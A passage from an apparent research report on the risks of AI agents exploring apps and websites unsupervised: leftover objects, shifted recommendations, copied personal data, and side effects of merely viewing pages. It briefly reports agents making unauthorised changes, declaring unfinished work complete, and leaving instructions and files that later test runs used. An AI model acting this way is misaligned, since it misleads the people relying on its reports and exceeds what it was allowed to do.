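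Zhang, Chen and colleagues selected posts that described problems, so the study can't show how common they are. It is more useful for understanding who notices them. The person with the screen recording knew what should have been there, and the person who asked about the weather was watching. An exploring agent may run overnight with nobody watching. If it orders one item, the order looks normal in the account's history, and the owner may assume someone else in the household placed it.

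### How the risk builds up

If a share p of an agent's presses are consequential and each press is independent of the others, the chance that none of n presses is consequential is (1 - p)^n. The chance that at least one is consequential is therefore 1 - (1 - p)^n.

If p is 1%, this comes to 33% after 40 presses (AppAgent's limit for one goal) and 99% after 500. The last column below uses TAG-Nav's average number of forward actions per app.

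| Share of presses that are consequential (p) | 40 presses | 500 presses | 2,156 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 39% | 88% |
| 1% | 33% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Keeping the chance below 5% over 500 presses requires p to be at most about 0.01%, or one press in 10,000. Few people could guarantee a rate that low for an application they had never seen.

When the chance of at least one consequential press is close to 100%, the average number of consequential presses is more informative. This average is n times p, so 500 presses at 1% give an average of five. Unlike the formula for "at least one", it stays correct when presses influence each other, provided that p is the average share of consequential presses over the whole run.

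### Where independence fails

In a real application, presses influence each other. In the shared calendar, five random presses have a 92% chance of hitting the paper plane or "Clear" at least once. An explorer that tries each control once will hit both, but its risk on that screen then stops growing, whereas a random explorer could keep sending emails.

Earlier presses can also make later ones dangerous. A "Place order" button does nothing while the basket is empty, and the annotators for *WebGuard* had to complete some forms before they could record what the submit button did. An agent might therefore press a button ten times harmlessly, fill in an address for another reason, and then place an order with the eleventh press. Occasionally an earlier press makes a later one safer instead. For example, once an agent has switched on airplane mode, it can't send an email until the connection returns.

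The risk may change without any visible sign on the screen. Solodko and Wagle point out that nearly identical screens can differ in permissions, clipboard contents or login status, so the same action has different outcomes. A developer who measured p in an empty test account could get a much lower figure than for the same agent in a busy one. Links between records probably matter too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 21% to 22% of runs where the relevant item belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool. The rate was 9% to 11% where the item stood alone or the main complication was an outside recipient. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

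Danger can also be concentrated in a few applications. Suppose that p is 10% in one app out of ten and zero in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 40 presses in an app chosen at random, the chance of at least one consequential press is about 10%, compared with 33% if p were 1% in every app. The average number of consequential presses is the same in both cases, because an agent that lands in the dangerous app makes four on average. A developer who tried three or four apps without incident could easily conclude that exploration was safe.

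### How large p might be

No published study appears to have measured p for exploration. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would have a 27% chance of taking at least one irreversible action over 40 actions and a 98% chance over 500.

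There is good reason not to apply this figure to exploration, since these agents were in ordinary use. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may read and edit many files before doing anything final. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell whether some took place in simulations. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, which would tend to lower the figure. The figure could be higher for an exploring agent without safeguards, but it could also be lower if most of the agent's presses only opened menus.

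*WebGuard* labels 1,108 of nearly 5,000 actions as "high", but this 22% share is not a good estimate of p. Annotators were looking for controls that change something, so the share is far above what an agent would encounter by pressing whatever it saw. The average per website is more helpful. Annotators had up to an hour on each site and found almost six "high" actions on average. A thorough explorer should expect to encounter several on a typical site of this kind, however many harmless controls the site also has.

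## What exploration leaves behind

Exploration can leave behind residue such as leftover objects, altered settings and personalisation, and personal data that the agent copied into screenshots and app notes. When an agent makes a mistake during a task, the person who requested the task may notice it in the result. Nobody is waiting for the result of exploration, so residue can remain until a person or another agent finds it and takes it for real data.

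### Leftover objects and altered settings

Drafts, test entries, empty folders and subscriptions build up partly because cleaning is slow. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents on cloud-hosted Android phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. After each attempt at a task, the program only returns the phone to its home screen, so changes to files and the clipboard can carry over into the next attempt. Social media posts also remain, and resetting the phone cannot remove them. Beechey and colleagues see some benefit in this, because an agent that trains among leftovers should cope better with real phones. They also describe an optional clean-up phase in which the agent deletes what it created. However, an agent cannot delete objects it doesn't know about, which may include a draft that an email app saved automatically.

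Agents given a specific task seem to leave unrequested objects fairly rarely. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) counted tasks that required only finding information but in which the agent created or changed something anyway. This happened in 9 of 465 tasks for one agent and 2 of 466 for another. Both agents used commands instead of a screen, and neither had any reason to experiment, so an exploring agent would probably do this much more often.

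A leftover event is visible in the calendar, but an altered setting may show only through its effects, as when airplane mode cut off GUI-ReWalk's later runs. If an agent moves the shared calendar's time zone by an hour, the nine colleagues will see every meeting at the wrong time and may suspect a fault in the app before an agent that ran the previous night.

### Altered personalisation

Many services base their recommendations on what people have watched, liked or bought, so an agent that opens videos to learn how the player works also influences what the service recommends. The best available evidence on how quickly this happens comes from audits, in which researchers run automated accounts and record the recommendations. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) audited YouTube in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) audited TikTok in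 *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, as did Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. The accounts in all three audits followed scripts that favoured particular topics, and none was an exploring agent.

| Audit | What the accounts did | What happened to recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wu and Resnick, YouTube, August 2022 | Watched 40 videos on one topic, for up to 30 minutes each | The topic's share of the homepage rose, for example from 2% to 20% for the alt-right and from 11% to 37% for criticism of religion |
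| Baumann and colleagues, TikTok | Rewatched and liked matching videos and followed their creators | They shifted after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both together |
| Pecher and colleagues, TikTok, September 2025 | Watched, liked and bookmarked 25 cooking videos and 25 on a divisive topic, then did the same with matching recommendations | Matching videos soon made up about 70% of the feed, nearly all of them about cooking |

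An exploring agent would probably shift recommendations less per video, because it has no favourite topic and often goes back soon after opening something. Pecher and colleagues had accounts signal a lack of interest in a video by moving on after a second or two. Their TikTok accounts were also new, whereas someone's own account may have years of history to outweigh a few odd clicks. But an explorer that tries every control will press "Like" and "Follow", which are among the signals the TikTok audits used. It also has many opportunities to affect recommendations, since TAG-Nav's map of YouTube alone contains 483 transitions between screens.

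The effect also depends heavily on the topic. When Pecher and colleagues prepared accounts with only one divisive topic, those interested in US politics received 5,117 videos about it over 15 days, while those interested in climate change received six on that subject. The exact figures may not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits reproduce poorly and that their findings stay valid only briefly. The audits are good evidence that a few dozen to a few hundred videos can change a feed, but they don't reliably indicate how much a particular explorer would change it.

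Liu, Wu and Resnick also tried to remove the unwanted topic. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos, up to 40 times, reduced the topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average, and deleting the watched videos from the account's history reduced it by 77%. Refreshing the page alone did not reduce it. Someone who doesn't know that an agent has used the account has little reason to try either remedy.

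### Personal data in screenshots and app notes

An exploring agent changes data inside an application and also copies data out of it. In the shared calendar, a screenshot of the week might show a colleague's medical appointment or the name of a job candidate, and it will still show the event if the colleague later deletes it. If the employer gives all nine people's agents the same app notes, one person's private appointments may reach the other people's agents along with the notes.

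Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that screenshots from exploration may contain account-specific content, even though they used disposable accounts. They plan to share their maps only where they can release the underlying screenshots. Some of the models they tested ran on outside companies' servers, so screenshots sent to those models left the researchers' machines. If a hosted model explored the calendar, the medical appointment would also reach an outside company's servers.

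AppAgent's prompt told the model to leave details such as people's names out of its notes. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover stored screenshots, and a model may not always comply. A developer could check by searching the notes for every name and event title in the account. Checking the calendar for changes would not reveal these copied details, because copying an appointment doesn't change the original.

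### Notes that fit only one account

App notes can also mislead an agent because they describe the app as it appeared in the account an earlier agent used. Han and colleagues compared explorers on freshly installed apps and kept them logged out where that applied. Notes from such a run may describe a sign-up page that a logged-in user never sees. Orsini and colleagues advise people to rebuild a map under their own accounts when the account's state matters.

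Suppose an agent explores a shared calendar in a new, empty account. It presses "Clear", sees nothing happen, and notes that the control has no effect. Another agent later reads that note while working in a team's real account, where "Clear" deletes a week of events. The empty account protected the team's data during exploration, but it also led the first agent to write a note that could cause the second to delete that data.

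Han and colleagues train agents to judge notes before using them. The agent checks whether a note serves the same goal, fits what the agent has done so far and suggests a step that the current screen supports. It then follows the note, uses part of it or ignores it. These checks should catch a note about a button that has moved, but probably not the note about "Clear", because that button is still there and looks the same.

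The order in which an agent gathers its notes can also matter. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) used WebArena, a set of privately hosted websites for testing web agents, to test agents that carry notes from one task to the next. The agents succeeded significantly less often when the researchers shuffled the tasks. The usual order happens to start with easier tasks, which may give the agents better early notes.

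### What later runs inherit

Agents in benchmarks often share one copy of a website, so changes that one agent leaves behind can affect later work. In WebArena, a change that one agent proposes to a project on the GitLab site stays visible in every later task, according to *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026). *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) gives the example of an agent that rewrites a user's bio. If nobody restored the site, the next agent would find the new bio. Agents that work at the same time can also interfere with each other.

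Resets don't always happen between tasks. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) ran 108 WebArena tasks in each of three rounds and restored the sites at the end of each round. Changes to the sites could therefore carry over between tasks within a round, but not between rounds.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, measured this kind of carry-over in a small constructed test. One run asked a shared service to save a value after a short delay. A second run then set its own value, which the first run's delayed change overwrote. The second run failed in 150 of 200 pairs, although it had done nothing wrong. The other 50 pairs had no delay, so the first change arrived before the second run began. None of 200 pairs failed when each run had separate storage, or when the program waited for the first change and then restored and checked the service. The actions and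 delays were fixed in advance and no model took part, so the test shows how the problem arises, but not how common it is.

The same paper reviews the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly explain what they reset or deliberately keep, but only three give clear evidence that their runs are separate. The paper also cites an incident from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent left instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used.

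Residue can also make a task too easy. If one agent has created the folder a task asks for, the next agent may pass without doing anything. Beechey and colleagues fully reset their phones from time to time so that accumulated changes would not make their tasks trivial.

The largest measured effects come from coding agents. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task finished although its work still failed hidden tests. They gave five other agents the same requests, starting from the unfinished work, without warning them that it was unfinished. Success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start on the same tasks on one benchmark, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on another. The agents tended to accept the work they were given, and in most of the failed runs on the first benchmark, exactly the same tests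 failed at the end as at the start.

That residue came from a serious attempt at the same task, and most exploration residue would be less related to what a user later wants. But an explorer can leave similar residue when a model writes realistic goals for it. The explorer might create a "Team meeting" on Thursday to learn how events work. If a user later asks for a team meeting on Thursday, the agent may find the event and report that the job is done, although nobody has received an invitation.

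### Comparing the data before and after

The before-and-after comparison that Reintjes and colleagues made of a database also works for an account, if the developer can export or list its data before exploration and again afterwards. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this method to score agents in replicas of four workplace services, including Google Calendar. Every record has a permanent identifier. If B is the set of identifiers before a run and A is the set afterwards, the comparison produces three lists:

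- Added records have identifiers in A but not in B.
- Deleted records have identifiers in B but not in A.
- Changed records have identifiers in both sets but different contents.

For each task, the program has a list of expected changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other difference counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task. An agent exploring without a user's task has no expected changes, so every difference is either a side effect or a change that would have happened anyway.

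The comparison needs to cover data the agent had no reason to touch. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent that must mark five invoice emails as read fails if it changes any other message. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* covered only the requested result, so an agent that created a second, unwanted record could still pass.

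The comparison itself is also worth testing. Before its experiment, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) planted known damage in each type of database and required the comparison to find it. It never accepted the agent's own report as evidence. A developer could run a similar test on the calendar by deleting one event and changing one setting by hand.

*Agent-Diff* gives each run its own private copy of the data, so background changes are easy to exclude. In a live account, colleagues and automatic updates also change the data. The developer can first compare two exports from a period when the agent was idle to learn which fields change without it, then match the remaining differences against a log of the agent's actions. The name attached to a change is weaker evidence if the agent and a colleague share an account.

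The timing of the second export matters too. When Casheekar and Tangirala checked the service immediately after each run, they saw only 50 of 200 changes, though all 200 eventually went through. Waiting longer catches more delayed changes, but it also gives colleagues more time to make their own.

An export may not show what a service has inferred about someone's interests, but the developer can look for signs of this by comparing recommendations. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to fetch an account's next 200 TikTok videos without signalling whether anyone watched them. The researchers used it on eight accounts and could distinguish those with a transferred interest in cooking from baseline accounts. A developer would need a similar baseline, because feeds change from day to day even without an agent.

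### The shared calendar before and after

Suppose a developer exports the nine colleagues' calendar, lets an agent explore it for half an hour through one colleague's account, and exports it again. The agent presses all five controls on the main screen. It also changes the team's time zone and sends an invitation to a client whose address it found in an event. The comparison might show these differences:

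| Difference | Type | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week's 14 events are missing | Deleted | Agent | The log shows a press on "Clear" while this week was on display |
| The client is now a tenth member | Added | Agent | The agent typed the client's address into the invitation form |
| The team's time zone is Paris instead of London | Changed | Agent | The log shows the agent using that switch |
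| There is a new "Supplier call" next Tuesday | Added | A colleague | The agent never opened the form for new events |
| 31 events have a new "last synced" time | Changed | Automatic update | The same field changed while the agent was idle |

The bell's setting is missing from this table because it is stored on the phone, so the developer has to list the phone's settings separately. The comparison also misses both emails. It shows that the client has joined, but not that they received an invitation. If the developer removes the client, restores the events and corrects the time zone, a third export will match the first apart from background changes, but the invitation will still be in the client's inbox. Pysklo and colleagues' replicas have the same gap by design. They leave out notifications, which the agents cannot see and which don't affect the score.

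A record of what the agent did can fill part of this gap. The audit in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* examined the requests that agents sent to each platform, so it could in principle show a message that left no trace in the final data. In the calendar, the log of presses would show that the agent pressed "Send" on the invitation form, and the label makes the effect clear. The log would also show a press on an unlabelled paper plane icon, after which the screen looked the same, but not that this press emailed eight people. To find that out, the developer would have to check the provider's record of outgoing mail or ask a recipient.

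## Learning from labels, hovering and tooltips without clicking

An agent that finds out what a paper plane icon does before clicking it can avoid sending an email by accident. The table lists read-only ways to find out what a control does, starting with those that interact with the application least.

| Source | What it can reveal | Where it works | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Button names, prices, warnings | Everywhere | Many icons have no words beside them |
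| Icon shape | Conventional functions, such as a gear for settings | Everywhere | One icon can have several meanings |
| Accessibility tree | Name, role, description, whether the control is enabled | Computers, phones and the web | Missing or wrong names |
| Link address | The page a link leads to | Mostly websites | Most buttons have no address |
| Tooltip | A short name or explanation | Devices with a cursor | Touch screens |
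| Scrolling | Controls further down the page | Everywhere | Shows more controls without explaining them |
| Opening a menu | The commands inside it | Everywhere | The agent must recognise which controls open menus |
| Help page or manual | Procedures, and sometimes consequences | Well-documented software | Outdated or missing for in-house software |

An agent can read text, icons, the tree and link addresses without taking any action in the application. Hovering and scrolling move only the cursor or the page. Opening a menu usually takes a press, which normally just displays more controls. Even these small steps occasionally change data, as when opening a message marks it as read.

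### Visible text and icons

Some agents start by studying the screen. Liu and colleagues' system gives a planning model a screenshot of the unfamiliar program and prompts it to propose what to explore. Under the prompt's instructions, the model may use general knowledge about software but must not invent controls that the screenshot doesn't show. It must also ignore the operating system's bars and the buttons that close or minimise the window, which keeps some irrelevant controls out of the plan.

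Icons are less reliable than words. *AutoGUI* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two similar magnifying glasses, one for searching and one for zooming. An agent can often tell them apart by what is nearby, since a magnifying glass beside a text box probably searches and one beside a photograph probably zooms. But a paper plane at the top of a calendar has nothing similar beside it to indicate what it does.

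### Names and roles in the accessibility tree

The role in a control's entry can be as useful as its name. A link usually opens another page, while a switch changes a setting. The agent can also learn from the control's state. If the tree lists "Place order" as disabled, pressing the button will do nothing for now.

A page's underlying structure also contains controls that are out of view. When Nica and colleagues had three people explore a well-stocked copy of GitLab for an hour, they counted an average of 2,382 functions in the structure of the pages but only 1,606 on the visible parts. An agent that can read the structure therefore learns of nearly 50% more functions without scrolling.

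However, many controls lack a useful name. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured this in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to build agents. They counted images and controls with no visible text and checked whether the developer had supplied a description.

| Type of element | With a description, 2017 collection | With a description, 2024 collection |
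|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 45.3% | 72.3% |
| Images | 9.6% | 58.4% |
| Text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers | 2.2% | 27.2% |
| All elements that need a description | 17.7% | 57.3% |

In the 2024 collection, 62.8% of tappable icons and buttons without text, a group that would include the calendar's paper plane, had a description. The rates were lowest for text fields, switches and similar controls, the ones that change settings and data.

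The collections cover different apps, so the table doesn't show that developers improved between 2017 and 2024. It also makes the lack of descriptions look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the images are decorative and need no description, and a switch without a description often has a text label next to it. But an agent that tries everything will find descriptions missing more often than an agent with a task. In the 2024 collection, 70.0% of the icons that people tapped during tasks had descriptions, compared with 61.0% of the other icons on the same screens.

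Even one unnamed button can matter if it sends or deletes something. *Unblind Your Apps* (2020) examined 10,408 Android apps and reported that more than 77% had at least one image button without a label. Websites can have the same gap because a developer can publish an icon button without giving it a name.

On computers, whole panels can be missing from the tree. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which describes a large collection of training data for agents, gives the example of System Settings on Macs. Some of its controls have no entry in the tree, so the team used an image-recognition program to find them in screenshots. That program can locate a switch, but the agent can't tell from the position alone what the switch controls.

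The tree can also mislead. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a tool for operating software through accessibility data, warns that entries can be wrong or outdated, and that some list actions that don't work reliably. Checking the labels wouldn't catch every such error. In *ScreenAudit* (2025), accessibility experts reviewed a tool that uses a language model to find poor labels in mobile apps. One expert pointed out that neither this tool nor its rivals test what the controls do. Such a tool would probably not flag "Clear", because the label is readable.

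### Link addresses

On a website, the agent can read a link's address in the page's structure, and many browsers display it when the cursor rests on the link. The address may show that the link leads to another site, downloads a file or logs the user out. A link whose address begins with "mailto:" opens a new email without sending it.

An agent can also map a site from its addresses with little effort, but this works less well when the account holds little data, as Nica and colleagues found in GitLab. On a copy with a signed-in user but no projects, their link-following program found 30.5% of what people had found on the full copy, while the agent that could also fill in forms found 74.9%. The order of visits also mattered, as a version that followed each chain of links as far as it went found only 15.7% on the full copy because an early link led it into GitLab's enormous help section.

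Most buttons have no address, since pressing them runs code instead of opening a page. In a web version of the nine colleagues' calendar, the settings gear might be a link with "/settings" in its address, but "Clear" would almost certainly be a button. An agent can therefore learn much more from addresses about moving around a website than about sending, buying or deleting. Phone apps rarely show addresses at all.

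### Hovering and tooltips

A tooltip typically gives an icon's name, sometimes with a keyboard shortcut or a sentence of explanation. Some programs also use tooltips to explain why a button is disabled. Many web pages keep the tooltip's text in their structure, where an agent can read it without moving the cursor. Others create it only when the cursor is over the icon, so the agent has to hover and take another screenshot.

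Tooltips are most useful for desktop toolbars with dozens of small icons that may have no visible text. They add little when they repeat a button's visible label. Researchers have studied missing descriptions much more than missing tooltips, so it is hard to say how often an agent would hover and find no tooltip.

Touch screens mostly rule this method out. Android developers can attach a tooltip that appears during a long press, but apps also use long presses to select messages, move icons and open menus. In WhatsApp, holding down the microphone button records a voice message and letting go sends it. An agent that long-pressed this button to read its name could send a silent voice message, a second or two long, to the chat.

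Connecting a mouse to an Android device, or using a virtual one, can restore hovering, since Android can show the same tooltips under a cursor. But a developer who designed an app for touch may not have written any tooltips.

### Scrolling and opening menus

Scrolling can reveal warnings as well as more controls. On GitHub, a website for sharing program code, a project's settings page has a section near the bottom called "Danger Zone", which contains the button for deleting the project. An agent that reads the whole page before pressing anything learns which controls the designers considered risky. It should keep the cursor away from form fields while scrolling, because in some desktop programs, turning the scroll wheel over a number or list changes its value.

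An agent can open a menu to read the names of commands without running them, and can normally close it with the Escape key. On computers, three dots after a command usually mean that the program will ask for more information before it acts. "Share…" should open a form, while "Share" may share the document immediately.

An agent can mistake another control for a menu, as a newcomer might with the calendar's bell. The accessibility tree can mark controls that open a menu or dialog, if the developer supplied that information. Without the mark, the agent has to judge from appearance, and if it guesses wrong, it activates a control it only meant to inspect.

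### Help pages and manuals

Documentation can explain effects that don't appear on any screen. For example, a company handbook might state that clicking the paper plane icon in the calendar emails all the other members. Labels, tooltips and menus are unlikely to be that explicit.

*OS-Wizard* (2026) uses documentation to direct exploration of specialised software. Its model can receive a document along with the screenshot and the accessibility tree, and proposes one action that a real user might take next. The model is prompted not to assume anything about the application's hidden state. The agent still explores by acting in the application, with the manual guiding its choices, so it could become more likely to take a consequential action that the manual describes.

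There is some evidence that written instructions help agents carry out tasks. In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model a written plan with each task on a Linux desktop. Its success rate rose from 24.8% to 28.2% with plans by people and to 30.8% with plans by OpenAI's o3. A manual would probably help less, because each plan was written for the exact task. The paper also argues that knowledge of what individual controls do is harder to supply in advance, because it is often implicit and nobody can fully identify what an agent will need.

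### How well models predict what a control does

Shi and colleagues also tested models' prior knowledge of 292 applications with multiple-choice questions. In one test, the model saw a control inside a red box and chose its function. In another, it saw where an action would take place and chose the screenshot that would result.

| Model | Correct function | Correct next screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 71.0% |
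| o3 | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 84.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 49.8% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the tests used different questions and the wrong screenshots resembled the right one. They still suggest that a model can know what a control is for but be unsure what will happen next. An 84% success rate could also still lead to many accidents. If an agent had that chance of being right about each of the calendar's five controls, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all five only 42% of the time.

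The effects of controls that look alike are harder to predict. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tested models on groups of controls with similar appearances but different functions, again using still screenshots and multiple-choice answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, predicting 70.3% of outcomes correctly. It scored 89.3% for typing, 66.0% for ordinary clicks and 61.5% for hovering. In 18.0% of all questions, it chose the outcome of a look-alike control. These errors are more dangerous than random ones because the answers sound reasonable.

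The surrounding screen seems to help models identify a control. In a related test, models had to find the control that performed a given function, and most did better when the control had many neighbours. Gemini found 73.8% of the targets in crowded areas and 64.8% in sparse ones. In a toolbar of text-formatting buttons, the other buttons help show what each one does, whereas an isolated icon can be identified only by its shape.

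Current models would probably score higher, because these models were from 2025 and agents have since become much better at using unfamiliar software. But neither benchmark was designed to test whether a model knows who or what an action will affect. For example, "Sends the schedule" could count as a correct description of the paper-plane icon whether the schedule goes to one person or eight.

Researchers have also built systems that describe controls automatically, and the most accurate ones rely on pressing the controls. In *AutoGUI*, Li and colleagues had a program click or hover over controls on websites and in Android apps. A language model then compared the screen contents before and after, and inferred what each control did. On a sample of 145 cases, 96.7% of the descriptions the system kept were correct, compared with 95.5% for a trained person. Without the steps that discard broken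 pages and check the answers, the figure was 64.5%. The high score therefore depends on seeing what each control did and on rejecting doubtful cases. An agent can't do either if it must decide about every control before pressing it.

A direct comparison suggests that seeing the next screen often helps only a little. In *Caption*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and Nie (2025) generated names for image buttons with and without the screen that followed. Raters preferred the names based on both screens 39.5% of the time, preferred those based on the first screen alone 34.3% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Xie and colleagues also measured a modest gain from a second screenshot.

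Zhong and colleagues found that the next screen helped most when a button used a generic picture or did something its appearance didn't suggest. These exceptions are the ones that matter for safety, because an agent can reasonably trust its guess about most icons but can't reliably identify an exception from the icon alone.

### What inspection cannot show

Suppose the calendar's web version shows the tooltip "Publish" when the cursor rests on the paper plane icon. The agent can infer that the icon probably isn't for writing a private message, but it can't tell whether the schedule will go to the team, the whole company or a public web page, because the tooltip doesn't name the recipients.

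Several other facts can stay hidden however carefully the agent looks:

- **Effects on the server.** A button for saving an event may also notify everyone invited to it. The code that sends those notifications runs on the provider's machines, outside the page the agent can read.
- **Defaults applied on saving.** The form behind "Invite" may ask only for an address, while the server decides whether the new member can edit events or just view them.
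- **Screens that appear only after an action.** The agent can't see whether "Clear" asks for confirmation until it presses "Clear". GitLab's project pages are another example.

The agent can fill a few of these gaps from the account's history, if it has any. If the calendar keeps an activity log, an old entry might read "Schedule published to 8 members", and the membership page might show what access earlier guests received. The agent can read both without publishing anything or inviting anyone.

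### The case for survey actions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose that agents use "low-cost survey actions (hover, scroll)" before committing to anything. For agents that type commands instead of using a screen, they recommend starting with commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder. Their position paper is based on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and includes no experiment.

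The argument for hovering first is that it takes one action and rarely does harm, while a wrong click can delete a week of events. Wang and colleagues also describe agents that treat "Confirm Delete" exactly like "Next". Gathering information first would give such an agent a chance to notice the difference, but this only helps if the agent acts on what it reads.

However, hovering once over each of the 1,606 functions that people saw on screen in GitLab would use 80% of the 2,000 actions that Nica and colleagues allowed their explorers. It makes more sense to read the text and the accessibility tree first, then hover only over the controls that are still unclear.

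According to a principle in the same paper, an agent can learn how a system works from its responses alone, as long as the agent's probes can distinguish the possible responses. Hovering can fail to meet this condition. Suppose two calendars have the same "Publish" tooltip, but publishing emails eight colleagues in one and posts to a public page in the other. Hovering gives the same result in both, so the agent can't learn which calendar it is using, however often it hovers.

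The next table applies the proposal to the web version of the nine colleagues' calendar, assuming its developers filled in the accessibility tree properly.

| Control | What a survey reveals | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bell icon | It is a switch named "Reminders", currently on | Whether it affects one device or the whole account |
| Paper-plane icon | Its tooltip is "Publish" | Who receives the schedule |
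| "Invite" | It opens a form with an address field and a Send button | What access the recipient gets |
| "Clear" | It is an enabled button, and its tooltip repeats the label | What it clears, and whether it asks first |
| Settings gear | It is a link to the settings page | Whether the time zone there applies to everyone |

The survey corrects a newcomer's guess about the bell and casts doubt on the one about the paper plane, but it doesn't explain "Clear", which the agent may still think empties the search box. On a phone, the agent would have no tooltip to read. If the paper plane were also among the roughly one-third of icons that lack a description, the agent would have to guess from the picture again.

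## When reading changes data, and how read-only access is enforced

Even read-only inspection can have side effects, because some applications change data when a user only views something. A developer who wants exploration to change nothing has to handle both these changes and the cases where an agent presses a control it should only have read.

### What opening and viewing can change

Opening an email normally marks it as read. This rarely matters in a private inbox, but in a shared support inbox, colleagues may assume somebody is already handling the message and leave the customer without a reply. A program that fetches mail directly can avoid this problem. With IMAP, a common protocol for reading mail on a server, it can request a message's text using either BODY, which marks the message as seen, or BODY.PEEK, which does not, according to a programming library's documentation on Docs.rs.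 The Courier mail server's documentation describes a similar pair of commands. An agent that opens messages on screen can't choose between them because the mail app controls which command is sent.

A person can mark an opened email as unread but can't take back a read receipt, which tells the sender that the recipient has opened a message. Google Messages lets users turn receipts off, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. WhatsApp does too, but Guiding Tech's *What Is Read Receipts in WhatsApp and Should You Turn Them Off* reports that the setting doesn't cover group chats or voice messages. An agent that opens a group chat just to see which buttons it contains could therefore show the senders that the account's owner has read their messages, and they may wonder why the owner hasn't replied.

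Some services also reveal who looked at a post or profile. Periskope, a software vendor, says people who post a WhatsApp Status can see who viewed it, unless either person has turned off read receipts. LinkedIn shows members some of the people who visited their profile, though visitors can browse privately.

A single-use link, such as one for resetting a password, may stop working once anyone opens it. If an agent exploring an inbox follows the link, the owner may have to request another. *State Change On Get*, an anonymous guide for programmers from skill-wiki, warns that virus scanners and link-preview generators can also trigger "click here to confirm" links. Sites can avoid this by having the link open a page with a "Confirm" button, so that only pressing the button changes anything.

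### Hovering and scrolling can load a page

An agent may rest the cursor on a link to read its tooltip. On some websites, this also makes the browser load the linked page in advance, so that it appears instantly if the user clicks. Chrome's *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* (2022, updated January 2026) describes settings that a site can choose. With one setting, Chrome on a computer loads a page after the cursor has rested on its link for 200 milliseconds, and with a more eager one, after 10 milliseconds. On phones, the same settings can load pages shortly after their links scroll into view, so an agent can also trigger loading just by scrolling.

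Loading a page early is harmless unless the server does more than return the page. MDN's *Speculation Rules API* lists addresses that have such side effects, including those that sign the user out, add an item to a basket, text the user a login code or use up one of a reader's free articles for the month. Chrome keeps only two pages loaded through hovering and discards the older one when the cursor reaches a third link, but discarding a page doesn't undo changes on the server, such as an item added to a basket.

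The risk is small, though. *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching*, from dri.es, points out that browsers don't load arbitrary links on a page unless the site asks them to. A careful site also excludes the dangerous addresses. A developer can easily remove the problem by turning off Chrome's "Preload pages" setting before exploration begins.

### The web's rule for safe requests

Every request to a web server has a method that indicates its purpose. GET asks for a page, while POST usually submits something, such as a form or a message. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2021), a draft of the current standard, RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, as are the less common methods HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. Because of this rule, developers can let search engines crawl the web and browsers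 fetch pages in advance without fear of causing harm.

A safe request can still have side effects. Most servers record each request in a log, and opening an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Under the standard, the sender isn't accountable for such effects because it didn't request them, but the advertiser still pays. AppAgent, for example, backs out of an advertisement once the model recognises it, but by then the advertiser may already have been charged for the tap.

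Site owners are responsible for making GET safe. If an address ends in "page?do=delete", for example, Fielding and colleagues require the owner to disable the deletion when the request is a GET. The protocol does not enforce this requirement, however. *Safe interactions*, a W3C talk from 2004, warned against publishing links that subscribe people to a mailing list or charge their credit card when followed, because search engines might follow them.

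Many developers published such links anyway, partly because of how they looked. A link can sit anywhere in a sentence or menu, whereas the simplest way to send a POST was a form with a button. In *A thought*, a May 2005 message to a web standards mailing list, Bicking suggested that developers preferred links because they gave more freedom in showing what a control would do. The standard of the time also left some room for exceptions. Under it, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve data, and Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that "SHOULD NOT" is formally defined as something weaker than a ban.

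### The Google Web Accelerator

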